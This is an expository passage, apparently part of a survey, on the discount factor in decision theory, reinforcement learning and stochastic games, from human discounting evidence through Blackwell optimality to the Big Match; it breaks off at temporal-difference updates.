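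### How people choose

Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue reviewed the evidence on human choices in 2002. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, quotes their verdict that the discounted-sum model "has little empirical support". In one of the studies they reviewed, from 1981, Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need later to give up 15 dollars now. The median answers were 20 dollars after a month, 50 after a year and 100 after ten years. If utility is measured in dollars, these answers imply monthly discount factors of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.98, so no single γ fits all three.

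*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* cites evidence of hyperbolic discounting in people, monkeys, rats and pigeons. It also notes that people discount large rewards less steeply than small ones. For example, someone who would wait an extra day for $1.1 million instead of $1 million might not wait a day for $1.10 instead of $1. Neither γ^t nor 1/(1 + kt) captures this effect, because both apply the same weight to rewards of every size.

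Frederick and colleagues found that when they left out studies with delays of a year or less, discount rates no longer fell as the delay grew. This suggests that much of the decline happens in the near future. David Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic discounting reflects this by multiplying every delayed reward by an extra constant factor on top of γ^t. With γ = 0.99 per day and an extra factor of 0.7, a reward of 110 tomorrow is worth about 76 today, less than a reward of 100 today. But 110 in 31 days is still worth more than 100 in 30 days, since the extra factor applies to both. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, report that people with such preferences save too little compared with exponential discounters, even if they foresee their own changes of mind.

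Later experiments complicate this account. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found in 2015 that people showed little bias towards the present when choosing between sums of money, but a clear bias when choosing when to do tedious work. In the same year Yoram Halevy published experiments in which the same people chose again at a later date. At least half of them were time-consistent. About half of the rest had stationary preferences, so bias towards the present can't explain why they changed their minds.

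### A risk of unknown size

Shapley's players know the chance that play will stop. In 1998 the biologist Peter Sozou considered someone who faces a constant risk but does not know how large it is. If the risk has rate λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). Now suppose that the person's belief about λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance of surviving to time t is then the average over all possible rates:

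∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The result is exactly the hyperbolic weight. The ratio of each weight to the one before it rises with delay because dangerous worlds make up a shrinking share of the average. If the daily survival chance is either 0.5 or 0.99, with equal probability, tomorrow's weight is 0.745 of today's. But the weight of day 31 is 0.99 of the weight of day 30, because the chance of surviving to day 30 in the dangerous world is almost zero.

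Sozou's argument explains why someone may treat the near and far choices differently, but not why they would change a plan. Someone who has survived 30 days has learned that the risk is probably small. With k = 0.2, their updated belief about the risk is again exponential, with mean 0.2/(1 + 0.2 × 30), or 0.029. Tomorrow's weight is then 0.972, so the 110 is worth 106.9 and the person still waits for it. Date-tied weights produce the same choices. The person changes the plan only if they return to the original belief, for example because each new promise comes from a different stranger and carries its own unknown risk.

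William Fedus and colleagues built a learning program on Sozou's result in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. Hyperbolic weights have no Bellman equation of the usual form, because the ratio of weights changes with delay. But they are averages of exponential ones:

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

The program therefore uses Q-learning to estimate values for several discount factors at once and adds them up with suitable weights.

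Fedus and colleagues first tested the method on a simple problem in which path number i has i² steps and ends in a reward of i. In each episode, the program draws a risk from an exponential distribution with k = 0.05. A path of 100 steps with a reward of 10 is therefore worth 10/(1 + 0.05 × 100) = 1.67 on average. A single γ of 0.975 correctly picks the best path but values this one at only 0.80. The average squared error across paths was 0.002 for the hyperbolic method and at least 0.57 for each single γ. When the true risks came from a uniform distribution, the hyperbolic method's advantage almost disappeared, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

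The hyperbolic program beat a strong existing program in 14 of 19 Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then built a version that also learned values for many discount factors but used only one of them to choose actions. This version did about as well, so they attributed the gain to learning values for many discount factors at once rather than to choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting.

### Axioms for agents that face chance

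Koopmans's programs contain no risk, and Pitis remarks that most later justifications of discounting leave it out too. Markov decision processes require preferences over lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for such preferences: a person can rank any two lotteries, the ranking has no cycles, mixing both lotteries with the same third one does not reverse their ranking (independence), and small changes in probability do not make preferences jump (continuity). Anyone who satisfies these axioms maximises the expected value of some utility function. Epstein (1983) added stationarity to the axioms and obtained a recursion in which the discount factor can vary but never exceeds 1.

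Pitis asked what preferences a rational artificial agent could have. The agent compares prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Pitis adds three axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Policies that lead to identical behaviour from a state are equally good there. The agent ranks later policies the same way just before and just after an action (dynamic consistency). And a switch of policy ever further in the future makes a vanishing difference. The utility of taking action a in state x and then following a policy is then

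r(x, a) + γ(x, a) × expected utility of the next state

The proof starts from dynamic consistency, which implies that the utility before the action and the expected utility after it rank all later policies the same way. Two expected utilities that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only by an added constant and a positive factor. Here, the constant is the reward and the factor is the discount factor.

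The axioms do not require the discount factor to be the same everywhere. In Pitis's example, someone walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can jump down but not climb up. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. The following values for the other plans reproduce Pitis's results. The best plan from the high path is worth 70, or 60 if the walker first stays there for one more step. The best plan from the middle path is worth 80, or 70 if the walker first stays there for one more step. If γ = 0.9 on both paths, each step must have a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 on the high path and 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 on the middle path. Staying high forever would then be worth −30 and staying in the middle −20, which reverses their original ranking. Separate factors solve the problem, with a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5 on the high path,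 and a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 on the middle path.

Pitis's discount factors may even exceed 1 for some actions, as long as the future is discounted in the long run, much as in Yeh's eventual discounting. Epstein ruled this out by assuming that every imaginable sequence of events has a bounded utility, including one that repeats the same step forever. Pitis replies that an agent need not have preferences about sequences that cannot happen, such as a chess game in which a player repeatedly makes the same opening pawn move. A weakness of Pitis's approach is that it compares prospects that start from different states, and a real agent never chooses between such prospects. To make these comparisons, Pitis has to imagine a designer choosing where the agent will start.

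The reward hypothesis is Richard Sutton's claim that we can think of any goal as maximising expected cumulative reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues prove when it holds for rewards that depend only on the latest step. They start from preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. These preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and a further axiom, temporal γ-indifference, under which putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The utility of step t followed by history A is then r(t) + γ(t) × the utility of A. They checked the proof using the proof assistant Lean.

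Lotteries can measure how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another without assuming numerical values. For example, suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth nothing, and an extra step before either outcome has a reward of 1 and a discount factor γ(t) = 0.9. Then A after the step is worth 10, and B after the step is worth 1. One lottery gives A after the step with probability 1/1.9, and otherwise B without the step. A second lottery gives B after the step with probability 1/1.9, and otherwise A without the step. Each lottery is worth 10/1.9, or about 5.26, so the agent is indifferent between them.

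One way to measure γ is to compare the value of going through a step once with the value of going through it twice in a row. If these values are 10 and 19 for step t, then γ(t) = 19/10 − 1 = 0.9. The usual constant γ is correct only if this calculation gives the same result for every step.

Some goals violate these axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward function can't express a goal if someone considers its parts incomparable. A person may be unable to rank justice against mercy without being indifferent between them, but the axioms require either a preference or indifference.

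Preferences under a resource limit can also violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants to maximize income while keeping its expected energy use within a budget. Plan A earns 5 and is exactly on budget, plan B earns 10 but is one unit over, and plan C earns nothing and is one unit under. The firm prefers A to B. But if a coin toss decides between each plan and C, the firm prefers the mix with B, which is on budget on average and earns an average of 5, to the mix with A, which earns an average of 2.5. Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals with such limits fall outside their definition of a goal. That is a fair account of what rewards can express, but the axiom gives a firm with a real energy budget no reason to abandon that budget.

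Goals that depend on the past, such as a steady total, violate temporal γ-indifference instead. An agent whose goal is little variation may need to choose a low reward after a high one and vice versa. Bowling and colleagues handle this case by including earlier rewards in the state. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude more generally from such results that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and that two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences.

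### Risk neutrality

An agent that maximises expected discounted reward is indifferent to whether rewards at different steps are correlated. At γ = 0.9, a single coin toss that sets every reward to 1 or every reward to 0 has a value of 5. Tossing the coin again at each step to set that step's reward also has a value of 5, though many people would prefer this because good and bad luck partly cancel out.

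Matthew Sobel proved in 2013 that axioms for discounting lead to this indifference. If a person maximises expected utility and their ranking of random income streams satisfies the axioms, their utility must be a linear function of the discounted sum. The key axiom is, roughly, that if the difference between two streams is worth having by itself, the first stream is better than the second. A cautious person would reject this, because they may accept a bet that wins 12 on heads and loses 10 on tails, but refuse it if they already stand to lose 1,000 on tails of the same coin.

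Recursive preferences can model such caution without using a discounted sum. *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) describes all preferences over random streams that are both recursive and monotone. These include risk-sensitive preferences and those named after Uzawa and Epstein, in which the discount factor varies with consumption, as in the b(x) example above.

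### Rewards that last

So far a reward has counted only when it arrives. Dohmen and Trivedi consider rewards that the agent keeps and that lose value over time, such as a used-car dealer's stock. The dealer wants to maximise the discounted sum of the stock's total value at each step.

Suppose a car keeps a share δ of its value at each step. A car worth r on arrival then contributes r(1 + γδ + γ²δ² + …), or r/(1 − γδ), discounted to the day it arrives. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.8, a car worth 10 contributes 35.7. Since every car's value is multiplied by the same factor, the best policy is the same as under ordinary discounting, whatever the common rate of depreciation.

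Depreciation affects choices if goods lose value at different rates. At γ = 0.9, a car worth 10 that keeps half its value each step contributes 18.2, while a car worth 6 that keeps four fifths contributes 21.4. Since γ is the same for both, the dealer should buy the second car because it depreciates more slowly.

### Reading γ off choices

Economists say a model is identified when data can distinguish it from the alternatives, and Rawat's survey describes identification as the defining challenge of their field. The discount factor γ is hard to identify because, as Pitis proves, for any γ from 0 up to 1 there is a reward function that gives the same optimal policy and the same optimal values. That reward is the optimal value of each action minus γ times the expected optimal value of the next state.

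An observer who sees only what the can-collecting robot does can't tell a patient robot from an impatient one with different rewards. The robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low. At γ = 0.9, its rewards are 2 for searching and 0 for recharging. At γ = 0.5, rewards of about 8.6 and 6.8 give the same optimal values and, with suitable rewards for the other actions, the same best policy. The two models may still rank inferior policies differently, as the cliff example shows, which matters when an agent has not found the best policy.

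Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that choice data also do not determine the discount factor in a common class of economic models without further assumptions. It helps to assume that some observable fact affects later rewards but not present ones. For example, suppose two workers have the same job and pay, but one will get a larger pension by staying another year. Any difference in their behavior shows how much weight they give to the future. The method fails if the pension rule is also related to something the workers care about now.

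Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by setting the rewards themselves, but they usually pay in money. Someone who can borrow and save at the bank's interest rate should take whichever payment is worth more at that rate, however impatient they are. Their choice between 100 today and 110 tomorrow would reflect the interest rate or their trust in the experimenter. A modeller can also choose γ to fit other data. Benthall and Lujan describe a model by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith in which people have different discount factors, because this reproduces the extreme concentration of wealth. More patient people save more and end up rich.

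### Ramsey's objection

In 1928 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones. The objection is strongest when the later enjoyments belong to other people. With γ = 0.99 per year, one unit of well-being today counts as much as 152 units in 500 years. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* argues that such discounting can harm distant generations even when it is possible to keep well-being from ever falling.

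Under Koopmans's premises, continuity forces γ below 1 over an endless future, so anyone who wants to weight all generations equally in a plain sum has to give up one of those premises. Ramsey avoided the infinite total in another way. He added up how far each period falls short of the best attainable level of enjoyment, which he called bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall.

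## What happens as the discount factor approaches one

A subtraction like Ramsey's shows that when γ is close to 1, most of the discounted value comes from the long-run reward per step, and much less comes from what happens before the process settles down.

### Average reward and bias

The average reward g of a policy is its expected total reward over the first T steps, divided by T, in the limit as T grows. In the near-and-far example, it is 1 for the near choice and 2 for the far one. With finitely many states, the limit exists for every stationary policy, though it may depend on the starting state.

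Take the can-collecting robot that searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low. In the long run the battery is high five sixths of the time, and the robot collects 2 cans on average in each of those steps, so g = 5/3. If the robot starts with a high battery, its expected rewards are 2, 1.6, 1.68, 1.664 and so on, settling towards 5/3. Write the expected reward at step t as g + d_t, where d_t is the departure from the long-run level. The value is then

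V = Σ γ^t (g + d_t) = g/(1−γ) + Σ γ^t d_t

As γ approaches 1, the last sum approaches the plain sum of the departures, h = d₀ + d₁ + d₂ + …. Therefore

V = g/(1−γ) + h + a term that goes to zero

For the robot, h = 1/3 − 1/15 + 1/75 − …, or about 0.278. At γ = 0.9, the first two terms of the value's expansion add up to 16.944, and the exact value is 16.949. At γ = 0.99, they add up to 166.9444, and the exact value is 166.9449.

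The number h is the bias, or transient gain. With a low battery the robot's bias is −1.389, which is 5/3 less than with a high battery, because the robot must first spend one step recharging. If the rewards cycle forever, such as 1, 0, 1, 0, …, their departures from the average do not shrink to zero, and the plain sum of these departures alternates between 1/2 and 0. The discounted sum still approaches 1/4 as the discount factor approaches one.

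*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* traces the expansion to Blackwell's 1962 paper. Multiplying the expansion by 1−γ shows that (1−γ)V tends to g, the limit that Arrow and colleagues found for their ordering rules in 1951.

### What the average ignores

A finite gain or loss does not affect the long-run average reward, because dividing by T shrinks it to zero as T grows. Suppose a quick policy earns 0 once and then 2 forever, and a slow policy earns 0 three times and then 2 forever. Both have an average reward of 2, and they would even if the slow policy earned nothing for its first million steps. Their discounted values are 2γ/(1−γ) and 2γ³/(1−γ), so the quick policy's value is higher by 2γ + 2γ² at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, this difference approaches 4, the total of the two rewards of 2 that the slow policy misses.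 The policies' biases, −2 and −6, also differ by 4.

Two policies can have the same bias as well as the same average reward. For example, a policy that earns 1, then 1, then nothing has average reward 0 and bias 2, and so does one that earns 0, then 2, then nothing. Their discounted values are 1 + γ and 2γ, so the first policy is better by 1 − γ, which is positive for every γ below 1 but shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

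In 1969 Arthur Veinott arranged such comparisons into a sequence of increasingly strict criteria. A policy is n-discount optimal if its lead in discounted value over any other policy, divided by (1−γ)^n, does not tend to anything negative as γ approaches 1. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) explains that only the average reward counts at n = −1, and that the bias breaks ties at n = 0. In the last example, n = 1 is the first criterion that rules out the policy earning 0 and then 2.

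### Blackwell optimality

Blackwell optimality is the strictest of these criteria. A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some number below 1 such that, for every γ above it, no policy has a higher discounted value from any state. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. Neyman gives a short proof, which goes roughly as follows.

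1. The value of a stationary policy is (I − γP)^(−1) r, so each entry is a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
2. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ.
3. There are finitely many stationary non-random policies, so there are finitely many crossings in total.
4. Above the last crossing, the ranking of these policies from each state never changes. A policy that is optimal at one such γ is therefore optimal at all of them.

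Neyman also proves that this policy has the highest average reward, and that its expected total over the first k steps is within a constant of the best possible for every k. But it may not be exactly optimal for any particular deadline, as an example from Renault shows. The decision maker can go back and forth between two states, earning 1 and 0 in turn, or leave by a one-way route that pays 1 three times and then nothing. Going back and forth forever is optimal for every γ above about 0.755. With a known deadline, the best plan is to go back and forth until three or four steps remain and then leave, which earns 1 more than staying. Since the moment to leave depends on the deadline, no single stationary policy is optimal for all long deadlines.

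The same crossings split the range of γ from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals, and the set of optimal policies is constant inside each (Feinberg and He, 2026, *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*). The optimal policy switches once in the near-and-far example, at 0.794, and twice among the three paths that Kaelbling and colleagues compare, at about 0.585 and 0.909. The policies on either side of a switch have the same value there, so the optimal value changes continuously through it.

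Feinberg and He also show that a switch cannot happen at a γ where every state has the same value. At such a γ, it does not matter where an action leads, so the best actions are those with the largest immediate reward. The largest reward must then be the same in every state, so the same actions are optimal at every other γ above 0.

The discount factor above which a single policy stays optimal can be lower than the one above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. Suppose one option earns 81, −180 and 100 in a repeating cycle, and the other earns nothing. The cycle is worth (81 − 180γ + 100γ²)/(1−γ³), and the numerator is (9 − 10γ)², which is positive except at γ = 0.9. The cycle is therefore optimal at every γ, but at 0.9 doing nothing is optimal too. A program that solves the problem at 0.9 may return doing nothing, although its average reward is 0 and the cycle's is 1/3. *Reducing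 Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) therefore defines the Blackwell discount factor as a threshold above which *every* discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, which is 0.9 in this example. Solving one discounted problem above that threshold is enough to find a policy that is also optimal for average reward.

### How close to 1 the last switch can lie

If rewards and transition probabilities are unrestricted, the last discount factor at which the optimal policy changes can be arbitrarily close to 1. For example, if one option gives a reward of 1 at every step and another gives 0 at the first step and 1 + ε at every later step, the best choice changes at γ = 1/(1+ε), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Anton Schwartz with a similar point, that for any γ below 1, discounting can pick the wrong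 policy in some problem.

Small whole numbers do not prevent this either. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) construct a gamble on a row of n states. In the first state, the decision maker can stay for a reward of 0 or try to advance for a reward of −1. A try leads to the second state with probability 1/M and otherwise back to the first. Each later state before the last leads to the next with probability 1/M and otherwise back to the first. The last state gives a reward of 1 forever.

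One try succeeds with probability 1/M^(n−1) and takes n−1 steps, so trying is worthwhile when

γ^(n−1)/(1−γ) > M^(n−1)

An agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds and then earns 1 per step, so trying has an average reward of 1, while staying has an average reward of 0. With M = 10 and four states, γ has to exceed about 0.999 before trying is also optimal under discounting. With eleven states, 1−γ has to be below about one ten-billionth, which corresponds to an effective horizon of more than ten billion steps. At γ = 0.9999, the optimal policy in the eleven-state problem is still to stay.

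Allamigeon and colleagues also prove that the threshold cannot be arbitrarily small. If all rewards are whole numbers of size at most W and all probabilities are multiples of 1/M, the threshold for (1−γ)/γ is at least 1 divided by the product of 4W, M^(n−1) and the middle binomial coefficient of n+1. For the eleven-state gamble this bound is about 3 × 10^(−14), so the example is within a factor of a few thousand of the worst possible case. The proof uses the classical fact that a polynomial with whole-number coefficients cannot have a positive root very close to 0 unless some coefficient is large. Earlier proofs compared every pair of policies, but this one compares only pairs that differ in one state, which gives smaller polynomials.

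In a deterministic problem, M is 1 and the bound from the gamble gives almost no information. Allamigeon and colleagues instead build deterministic problems from polynomials that have a root very close to 1, in the same way that 81 − 180γ + 100γ² became a cycle of rewards. The distance from the root to 1 shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of states but more slowly than exponentially. They leave open whether it can shrink faster in other deterministic problems.

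When the threshold is this close to 1, methods whose running time grows with 1/(1−γ) are too slow, but linear programming is not. The number of digits needed to write a γ above the bound grows only in proportion to n and the number of digits in M and W, apart from smaller terms. Since γ is a coefficient in the linear program, a Blackwell optimal policy for one decision maker can be found in polynomial time. For two-player games in which the players take turns, Allamigeon and colleagues described polynomial-time computation as an open question in October 2026. Kalai has since reported a polynomial-time algorithm for such games, which should settle the question because Allamigeon and colleagues' bound also covers games.

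Other work relies only on the existence of a threshold. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to train models to reason in fewer steps. For any finite collection of training problems, the highest threshold is still below 1, so a single γ above it preserves the undiscounted optimum in every problem. The argument does not give a value for this γ, so the designer still has to guess one.

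### The case against discounting in endless tasks

A discount factor that is too low can make it optimal never to complete a task. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with positions 0 to 5 and a goal at 5. The five moves from 0 to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and there are no costs after that. Staying near 0 costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15 in total and staying costs infinitely much. At γ = 0.9, reaching the goal costs 11.4 and staying costs 10, so the optimal plan never reaches the goal. Reaching the goal becomes optimal only when γ exceeds about 0.916.

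Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that a better γ would not be enough for endless tasks, such as routing internet packets. Their argument concerns programs that can't store a separate action for every state. These programs use function approximation, a formula with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states, so they have to treat some states alike.

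Here is a small case. A shop's program offers each customer a red or a blue product. There are two types of customer, A and B, and a coin toss decides which type comes next. Type A pays 1 for red and nothing for blue, while type B pays 1.2 for blue and nothing for red. The program can't tell the types apart, so it has to offer everyone the same product. At γ = 0.5 the values are:

| Product offered | Value when A is in the shop | Value when B is in the shop | Average over both |
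|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Blue | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

A policy is usually called optimal if its value is at least as high as any other policy's from every state. Here, offering the same product to everyone is not optimal, whichever product it is. A program that could tell the types apart would offer each its own product, which is best from both states. Naik and colleagues accept that discounting does not cause this problem when a table can represent every policy. When policies are restricted, there may be no optimal one until γ is large enough, which in the shop means above 10/11.

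To rank restricted policies we need one number for each. A natural choice is to average the values over the states that the policy visits in the long run, weighted by how often it visits them. Let d(x) be the long-run share of steps that the policy π spends in state x. One step under π leaves these shares unchanged, so averaging both sides of the Bellman equation gives

Σ d(x)V^π(x) = g + γ Σ d(x)V^π(x)

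and therefore

Σ d(x)V^π(x) = g/(1−γ)

Every policy's average reward is multiplied by the same number, 1/(1−γ), so γ has no effect on the ranking. In the shop, red and blue have average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, and dividing by 1 − 0.5 gives the 1.0 and 1.2 in the table. The ratio between them would be the same at any γ. Naik and colleagues credit the identity to a 1994 paper by Singh and co-authors and to Sutton and Barto's textbook. It also holds for other weights on delay that have a finite sum, which then replaces 1/(1−γ).

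Despite the identity, a discounted learning program may not maximize average reward. Q-learning compares actions from the current state, without averaging over the states visited in the long run. In the near-and-far example, Q-learning at γ = 0.75 would learn to take the near option, whose average reward is half that of the far option. Naik and colleagues doubt that raising γ is a practical remedy, because the threshold depends on probabilities that the program doesn't have and most learning algorithms become unstable when γ is near 1. They recommend maximizing average reward directly.

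### Why the start may matter

This argument depends heavily on its weights, the long-run shares. These depend on the policy, so each policy is scored on the states it leads to. In the near-and-far example, the near choice scores 1/(1−γ) and the far choice 2/(1−γ), and the three steps of waiting do not count. The far choice would score the same if the wait were a million steps. But someone choosing from the start state would have to go through the wait.

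Scoring every policy by its discounted value from a fixed start state also gives one number per policy, so a best restricted policy can be defined without dropping γ. Naik and colleagues reject this approach because it gives too much importance to the early part of a life that never ends, and the start state may never come up again. The shop example supports their objection. If the first customer is of type A, then at γ = 0.5 the score from the start favours always choosing red because of a single sale. Their objection is weaker when an early choice can't be undone, since early choices then determine which states the decision maker will ever see.

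Some tasks also have their own discount factor, which comes from an interest rate or a chance of ending that the agent cannot influence. If play stops with probability 1−γ at each step, as in Shapley's model when the stop probability is constant, there is no long run to average over. An agent with a 0.75 chance of surviving each step is right to take the near option. The case against discounting is therefore strongest when nothing in the task fixes γ, the task does not end, and its early steps have no lasting effect.

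### The Big Match

Adding an opponent can change what happens as γ approaches 1. If the players take turns, Blackwell optimal strategies still exist, because each player needs to consider only finitely many non-random strategies. In Shapley's games the players choose at the same time and may have to randomize, and the best probabilities for each action can keep changing however close γ gets to 1.

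The standard example is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. At each step the row player waits or commits, and the column player chooses left or right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | 1 now and at every later step | 0 now and at every later step |
| Wait | 0, and play continues | 1, and play continues |

Let λ = 1−γ be the discount rate, and multiply all discounted sums by λ so that a payment of 1 at every step is worth 1. The value of the game is then 1/2 for every λ. To check, put 1/2 into Shapley's equation as the value of continuing. Committing is worth 1 against left and 0 against right. Waiting is worth (1−λ)/2 against left and λ + (1−λ)/2 = (1+λ)/2 against right. If the row player commits with probability p, the two columns give

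p + (1−p)(1−λ)/2 and (1−p)(1+λ)/2

They are equal when p = λ/(1+λ), where both are 1/2. A column player who tosses a fair coin holds the row player to 1/2 whatever the row player does.

The optimal probability of committing is about 0.091 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0099 at γ = 0.99, and it tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. The limiting strategy is never to commit, so the row player receives nothing if the column player always chooses left. With a single decision maker, however, the policy that is optimal for γ near 1 also has the best average reward.

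Committing with a small fixed probability in each round is no better in the long run, because against a column player who always chooses right, the row player eventually commits and receives 0 from then on. For example, the strategy that guarantees 1/2 at γ = 0.99 earns about 0.01 against this opponent at γ = 0.9999.

Varying the chance of committing with the date does not help either. If the chances add up to infinity, the column player can always choose right, and the row player is certain to commit at the wrong time. If they have a finite sum, the column player can choose right until the chance of any later commitment is tiny, then left forever. Renault notes that neither kind of strategy guarantees the row player any positive amount.

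David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found in 1968 that the row player can do better by remembering the column player's choices. The row player keeps a counter k, which starts at some whole number, rises by 1 whenever the column player chooses right, and falls by 1 whenever the column player chooses left. At each step the row player commits with probability 1/k². If the column player often chooses right, the row player has already received high rewards and can take few risks. Frequent choices of left give the row player little reward but make committing attractive.

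Renault's version of the proof gives the game a score of 1/2 while the row player is still waiting, 1 after a successful commitment and 0 after a failed one. The claim is that the expected score, at any later step, is at least (k−1)/(2k). Suppose this holds for one fewer step. If the column player chooses left, the expected score is at least

1/k² + (1 − 1/k²) × (k−2)/(2(k−1)) = (k−1)/(2k)

and if the column player chooses right, it is at least

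(1 − 1/k²) × k/(2(k+1)) = (k−1)/(2k)

The claim therefore holds for one more step. While the row player waits, the number of lefts can exceed the number of rights by at most k−1, where k is the starting counter, because the row player always commits when the counter reaches 1. So almost half of the waiting steps give a reward of 1, as assumed in the score. With a starting counter of 10, the expected average reward over T steps is at least 0.45 − 4.5/T, and a larger starting counter brings the guarantee as close to 1/2 as you like. The row player doesn't need to know T or γ.

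### Values of games in the limit

The Big Match has the same value at every γ. In other games the value changes with γ, but Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that it still converges as γ approaches 1. For a fixed λ, a finite list of polynomial inequalities determines the optimal strategies and values. A theorem of Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg about such lists implies that, for small λ, the value is a power series in λ^(1/m) for some whole number m. The value therefore has a limit as λ goes to 0, and the average value of a game with T steps tends to the same limit as T grows.

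The fractional powers can slow convergence. In one of Renault's examples, play continues only while both players choose their first option, which pays 0. If exactly one of them switches, the row player gets 1 forever, and if both switch at the same time, the row player gets 0 forever. The value is 1/(1+√λ), or 0.909 at γ = 0.99 and 0.990 at γ = 0.9999, so dividing λ by 100 makes the gap to the limit of 1 only about ten times smaller. With one decision maker, the value scaled in the same way is g + λh plus smaller terms, so dividing λ by 100 makes the gap to the limit g about 100 times smaller.

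The existence of a limit does not show that a player can secure it without knowing γ. Researchers first proved that a player can do so in special cases. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966) treated games that never end, and *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* describes the 1966 result as covering games in which play keeps returning to every state whatever stationary strategies the players use. In these games, unlike the Big Match, no move is irreversible. In 1974, Kohlberg extended the result for the Big Match to all games with only one state that play can leave.

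Mertens and Neyman announced the general theorem in *Stochastic games have a value* (1982), which Shapley communicated to the journal that had published his 1953 paper. The full proof is usually dated 1981. For every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions, and every ε above 0, each player has a single strategy that secures the limit value to within ε in every sufficiently long game and in every discounted game with γ close enough to 1.

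The strategy keeps adjusting a fictitious discount rate. In the version Renault presents, the player uses the optimal stationary strategy for the current rate at each step, then updates the rate. The rate falls after high payments, which makes the player more patient, and rises after low ones, which makes the player go for quicker gains. The Big Match strategy fits the same pattern, because 1/k² is the optimal probability of committing at the rate λ = 1/(k²−1). A counter of 10 corresponds to a rate of 1/99, and the rate falls each time the column player plays right.

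Mertens and Neyman proved that the value exists but gave no direct formula for it. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* supplied one in 2019. When both players use non-random stationary strategies, Cramer's rule gives the row player's payoff from a given starting state as a ratio of two determinants, N/D, each a polynomial in λ. For any number z, these strategies define a matrix game with a row for each of the row player's strategies, a column for each of the column player's, and entries N − zD. The discounted value is the only z for which this game has value 0. To identify the limit value, the formula divides the value of the matrix game by λ^n, where n is the number of states, and lets λ go to 0. The result is positive if z is below the limit value and negative if z is above it.

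The Big Match has three states: the one in which play continues, and two in which the payment is fixed at 1 or 0. The matrix is

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | λ²(1−z) | −λ²z |
| Wait | −λ³z | λ³(1−z) |

For z between 0 and 1, the matrix game has value λ³(1−2z)/(1+λ), which is 0 at z = 1/2 for every λ, as it should be. Dividing by λ³ and letting λ go to 0 gives 1−2z, which changes sign at 1/2.

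The formula also suggests an algorithm that repeatedly guesses z, computes the sign, and halves the range in which the value can lie. Its running time is polynomial in the number of non-random stationary strategies, but that number grows exponentially with the number of states. In a game with 20 states and two choices per state, each player has more than a million such strategies.

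## The discount factor as a setting of the learning algorithm

Mertens and Neyman's player keeps adjusting a discount rate, although the goal is a high average payment. Researchers often use γ similarly, as a means to a goal that doesn't involve discounting. For example, they train a program with γ at 0.99 and then judge it by its total score, with every reward at full weight. γ is then a setting of the algorithm, like the size of its learning steps, and the best value is the one that leads to the highest score.

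In *Group Policy Gradient* (2025), the objective is the expected total reward of a finite episode, and γ appears only as a parameter of the algorithm. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, remark that few real-world tasks correspond to the discounted objective.

Setting γ = 1 often fails in practice, even when the total score is finite and is what counts. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports tests of TD3, a widely used algorithm for continuous movements, on a control task of limited length. TD3 learned the task at values of γ up to 0.99 and failed above that. The paper's method keeps the short horizon and learns a substitute reward, so that a program maximising the discounted sum also does well on the total. At γ = 0.99 this raised the average score from about 3,200 to about 3,400.

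### Where γ enters the updates

After a reward r and a move from state x to state y, temporal-difference learning changes its estimate V(x) to

V(x) + η × [ r + γV(y) − V(x) ]

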